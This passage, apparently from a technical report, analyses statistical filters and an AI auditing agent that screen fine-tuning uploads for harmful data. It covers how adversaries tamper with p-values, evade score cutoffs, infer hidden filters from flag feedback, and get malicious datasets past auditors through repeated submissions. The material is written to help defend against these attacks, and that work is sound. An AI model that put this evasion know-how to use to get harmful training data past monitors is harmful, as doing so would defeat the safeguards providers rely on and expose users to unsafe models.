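Storey's method treats nearly all p-values above 0.5 as benign. That was reasonable when the risky samples' scores averaged 3, but at an average of 1, about 32 of the 200 have p-values that high. The estimated number of risky samples drops from 197 to about 135, and the typical chance error is 100 in either direction. If a clean calibration set supplies the benign distribution, the cost rule then puts the cutoff near 0.77 instead of 0.48, and chance could easily move it to between 0.3 and 1.1.

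Central matching does much worse. Risky samples now make up about 1.2% of the data at the centre of the scores, and the fitted benign curve includes most of them. Even with unlimited data, a parabola fitted at the peak would give an estimate of about 17 risky samples. Re-estimating everything is good practice, but here it moves the cutoff in the wrong direction. The cost rule would raise it to 1.84, where it catches only 40 risky samples.

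### Tampering with the p-values

An attacker might instead want the filter to discard good data. Chen, Szechtman and Seri studied this with an adversary who knows which samples are benign and can change a few p-values before the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure runs. They simulated 1,000 tests, 100 of them non-null, with a 10% limit. Without interference the false discovery rate was 9%. The table gives the rate after the changes:

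| p-values changed | Non-null average 0 | Non-null average 1 | Non-null average 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

They also proved a lower bound on the damage, which can be large when the two groups nearly coincide, and an upper bound that shrinks as the groups move apart. Stricter limits were more vulnerable than loose ones. On real credit card data, with 100 frauds among 1,000 transactions, 10 changes raised the average share of false flags from 9% to 23%, and 20 raised it to 31%.

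The 75% looks worse than it is. With the non-null average at 1, the procedure often flags nothing, so a single false flag raises the proportion of false flags from zero to 100%. That one change added 1.4 flags on average, and 100 changes added only about 121. A developer with 10,000 samples would hardly notice losing one or two, but could no longer use the false discovery rate to support any claim to a customer. False flags do more harm if a flag also triggers a penalty, such as closing the customer's account.

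Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*, let the adversary alter the data and leave the p-values to follow. If the adversary alters a of the m₀ benign samples among m in total, and R is the number of flags afterwards, they prove that

FDR ≤ q × (m₀ − a)/m + a × E[1/R],

where a run without flags counts as R = 1. The first term says that the unaltered benign samples keep their usual limit. The second assumes the worst about the altered ones, that the filter flags them all. With the original scores of the running example, ten altered benign samples would raise the bound from 9.8% to about 18%.

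The 10% limit is reliable only when very few samples are altered. In a simple setting with 1,000 samples, the theorem guarantees the limit after one alteration if there are 100 outliers, and after nine if there are 300. On four real datasets, including card transactions and network connections, altering ten samples in 1,000 left the rate between 7% and 10%, but altering 200 raised it to between 45% and 70%. The stricter p-values of Bates and colleagues did not clearly help, because they protect only against an unlucky calibration set.

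Both studies assume that the calibration data are secure. Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues expect attacks on that data to be more powerful, because they would change the reference against which every sample is judged, but leave them for future work. They are probably right, since even accidental contamination can stop the procedure from flagging anything, and a risky share of 0.2% can be enough. A provider should at least keep customers from contributing to the calibration set. Conformal selection makes that harder, because it calibrates on a labelled part of the upload. A developer who merges scores from several contractors has a related problem, which *Distributed Multiple Testing with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) analyses for networks where an adversary controls some of the sources.

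### Comparing whole batches

Scores that are too weak to identify any one sample can still show that a dataset is unusual. In the running example, 200 risky samples with an average score of 1 raise the dataset's mean score by 0.02. The mean of 10,000 benign scores typically varies by 0.01. If the developer knew the benign distribution exactly, an alarm that goes off for 5% of clean datasets would catch about 64% of datasets like this one.

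With 10,000 calibration samples instead of exact knowledge, the figure drops to about 41%, because the calibration mean varies too. An alarm that ignores this extra variation goes off too often on clean data, as Fisher's combination test does.

Some tests work better than the mean. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, compare the ranks of a batch's scores with those of a clean reference set, and use the data to choose the test while keeping its error rate valid. One of their tests estimates the outliers' distribution and, in large samples with few outliers, is as powerful as a test given the true distribution. In the running example, the best possible test, given both distributions, would catch a little over 80% of such datasets.

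Their method also gives a lower bound on the number of outliers, which is the smallest number of samples one would have to remove before the rest could pass for clean. On particle collision data, with 10,000 events in each test set, this bound was much more informative than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. But the bound can be far below the true number. In the running example, applying the same idea to the mean score would typically give a 90% lower bound of around 20 when the true number is 200. The bound also doesn't identify which samples to delete, so the developer still has to reject the dataset, read more of it or rely on another safeguard.

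Small numbers of risky samples also escape batch tests. If only 20 of the 10,000 samples are risky and their scores average 1, even the best possible test would flag only about 8% of such datasets, compared with 5% of clean ones. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) describes a boundary that depends on how rare and how strong the unusual scores are. If they are too rare or too weak, a contaminated batch and a clean one become indistinguishable as the data grow. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the result to scores that are not normally distributed.

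Honest customers with unusual datasets are a more common problem. When a tenth of the benign samples concerned computer security and had an average score of 1, they raised the batch mean by about 0.1, five times as much as the evasive samples do here. An alarm on the batch mean that was sensitive enough to catch the evasion would also flag nearly every specialised upload. The batch mean is more useful for comparing batches on the same subject, or for deciding which uploads a person should review.

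### Crowding below the cutoff

If evasive samples barely passed the filter, they would collect just below the cutoff. In the running example, 285 benign samples, give or take 17, score between 1.3 and 1.49. If all 200 risky samples landed there too, the count would rise to about 485, and the excess would be obvious. A reviewer who read 30 samples from that band would find about 12 risky ones.

This check is easy and worth running, but a smooth histogram is only weak evidence against evasion. When the risky scores spread around an average of 1, only 14 of them fall in the band, which is less than the normal variation in the band's count. Some scores also clump without any evasion, such as the whole-number ratings from Reddy and colleagues' judge.

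### More scores, and private ones

Combining scores helps when evasion has affected only one of them. Suppose two scores are independent within each group, and the risky samples average d₁ on one and d₂ on the other. The best weighted sum separates the groups by

√(d₁² + d₂²)

standard deviations. If the first score has fallen to 1 but the second is still at 3, the combination reaches 3.16, slightly better than the original score. If both have fallen to 1, it reaches 1.41, and removing the top 20% catches about 141 risky samples instead of 110.

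The gain nearly vanishes when the scores are wrong about the same samples. Two scores at 1 with a correlation of 0.8 reach only 1.05 when combined. A second content classifier may therefore help little against samples like the identity ones of Qi and colleagues. A content classifier and a gradient score are a more promising pair because they measure different things, though nobody in the studies described here has tested such a pair against deliberate evasion. The developer should also calibrate the combined score rather than each score separately.

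Another precaution is to keep the scores secret, but Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this is enough. In one of their experiments, the adversary knew neither the detector's model nor its training data, and learned only which samples the detector had flagged. Using a different type of model, the adversary still raised the false discovery rate to between 50% and 67% on the four real datasets. The data were tables of numbers and the adversary aimed to cause false flags, so the result is little direct evidence about text written to avoid being flagged. It does suggest that telling customers which samples were flagged reveals a good deal about the filter. But if a provider withholds this information, honest customers can't fix their data or dispute a mistake.

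### What a worst case can promise

If risky samples could have any scores, a filter that uses only the scores can guarantee little, as the last column of the first table shows. When risky samples score exactly like benign ones, the filter catches the same share of both, so removing 20% of the data catches 20% of the risky samples.

A useful bound needs an assumption about how far evasion can move a score. Suppose nobody can lower a risky sample's score by more than δ without making it harmless. A cutoff of t then catches at least the samples that would have scored above t + δ without evasion. If δ is 2 and the cutoff is 1.49, the filter is guaranteed to catch at least 62 of the 200 risky samples. To guarantee 187, the developer would have to lower the cutoff to −0.51 and discard about 6,800 benign samples.

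It is hard to justify a value for δ, the most that evasion can lower a score. For image classifiers, researchers can certify how much a small change in the pixels can affect the output. But a person writing training data can replace the whole text, so there is no comparable limit on the size of the change. Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues suggest training detectors on altered examples or averaging their scores over random noise, but did not test either method. A developer could estimate δ by having a team try to evade the filter, but the largest reduction the team achieves is only a lower bound, since others might achieve more.

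### Testing the trained model

A test of the trained model doesn't use the sample scores, so lowering those scores isn't enough to pass it. If the test includes the right questions, it can also reveal effects that arise only from combinations of data.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of harmful requests, and it finished with a risk score from 0 to 10. They tried it on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs whose data passed ordinary content moderation, and on five benign ones, with 20 audits of each. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs that ended in a detection, with the cutoff set for two false positive rates:

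| What the auditor could use | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions to the models and benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor learned more from the data and the model's behaviour together than from either alone, because it used what it read in the data to decide what to ask the model. With all its tools, it detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. Many of the same models had looked fairly safe on the plain benchmark.

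The detection rates at 1% false positives are fragile because there were only 100 audits of benign jobs, so a single high score among them sets the cutoff, and all 100 came from the same five datasets. Removing the ability to run code lowered detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at 1% false positives, but only from 60.1% to 59.5% at 5%. Some of the false positives occurred because benign fine-tuning had weakened refusals in a few of the models. When auditing used only the data and the models, having a second auditor review ten audits of the same job raised detection at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%.

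Egler and colleagues say that attackers could still frequently evade the auditor. The rarity of malicious uploads is also a problem, as it was for single samples. If one upload in 1,000 is malicious, an auditor that detects 56.2% of them with a 1% false positive rate raises about 18 false alarms for every malicious upload it catches. If each attempt has an independent 44% chance of passing, a customer who can submit three malicious datasets has an 82% chance of getting at least one through. The provider therefore also has to decide what happens to an account after the first alarm.
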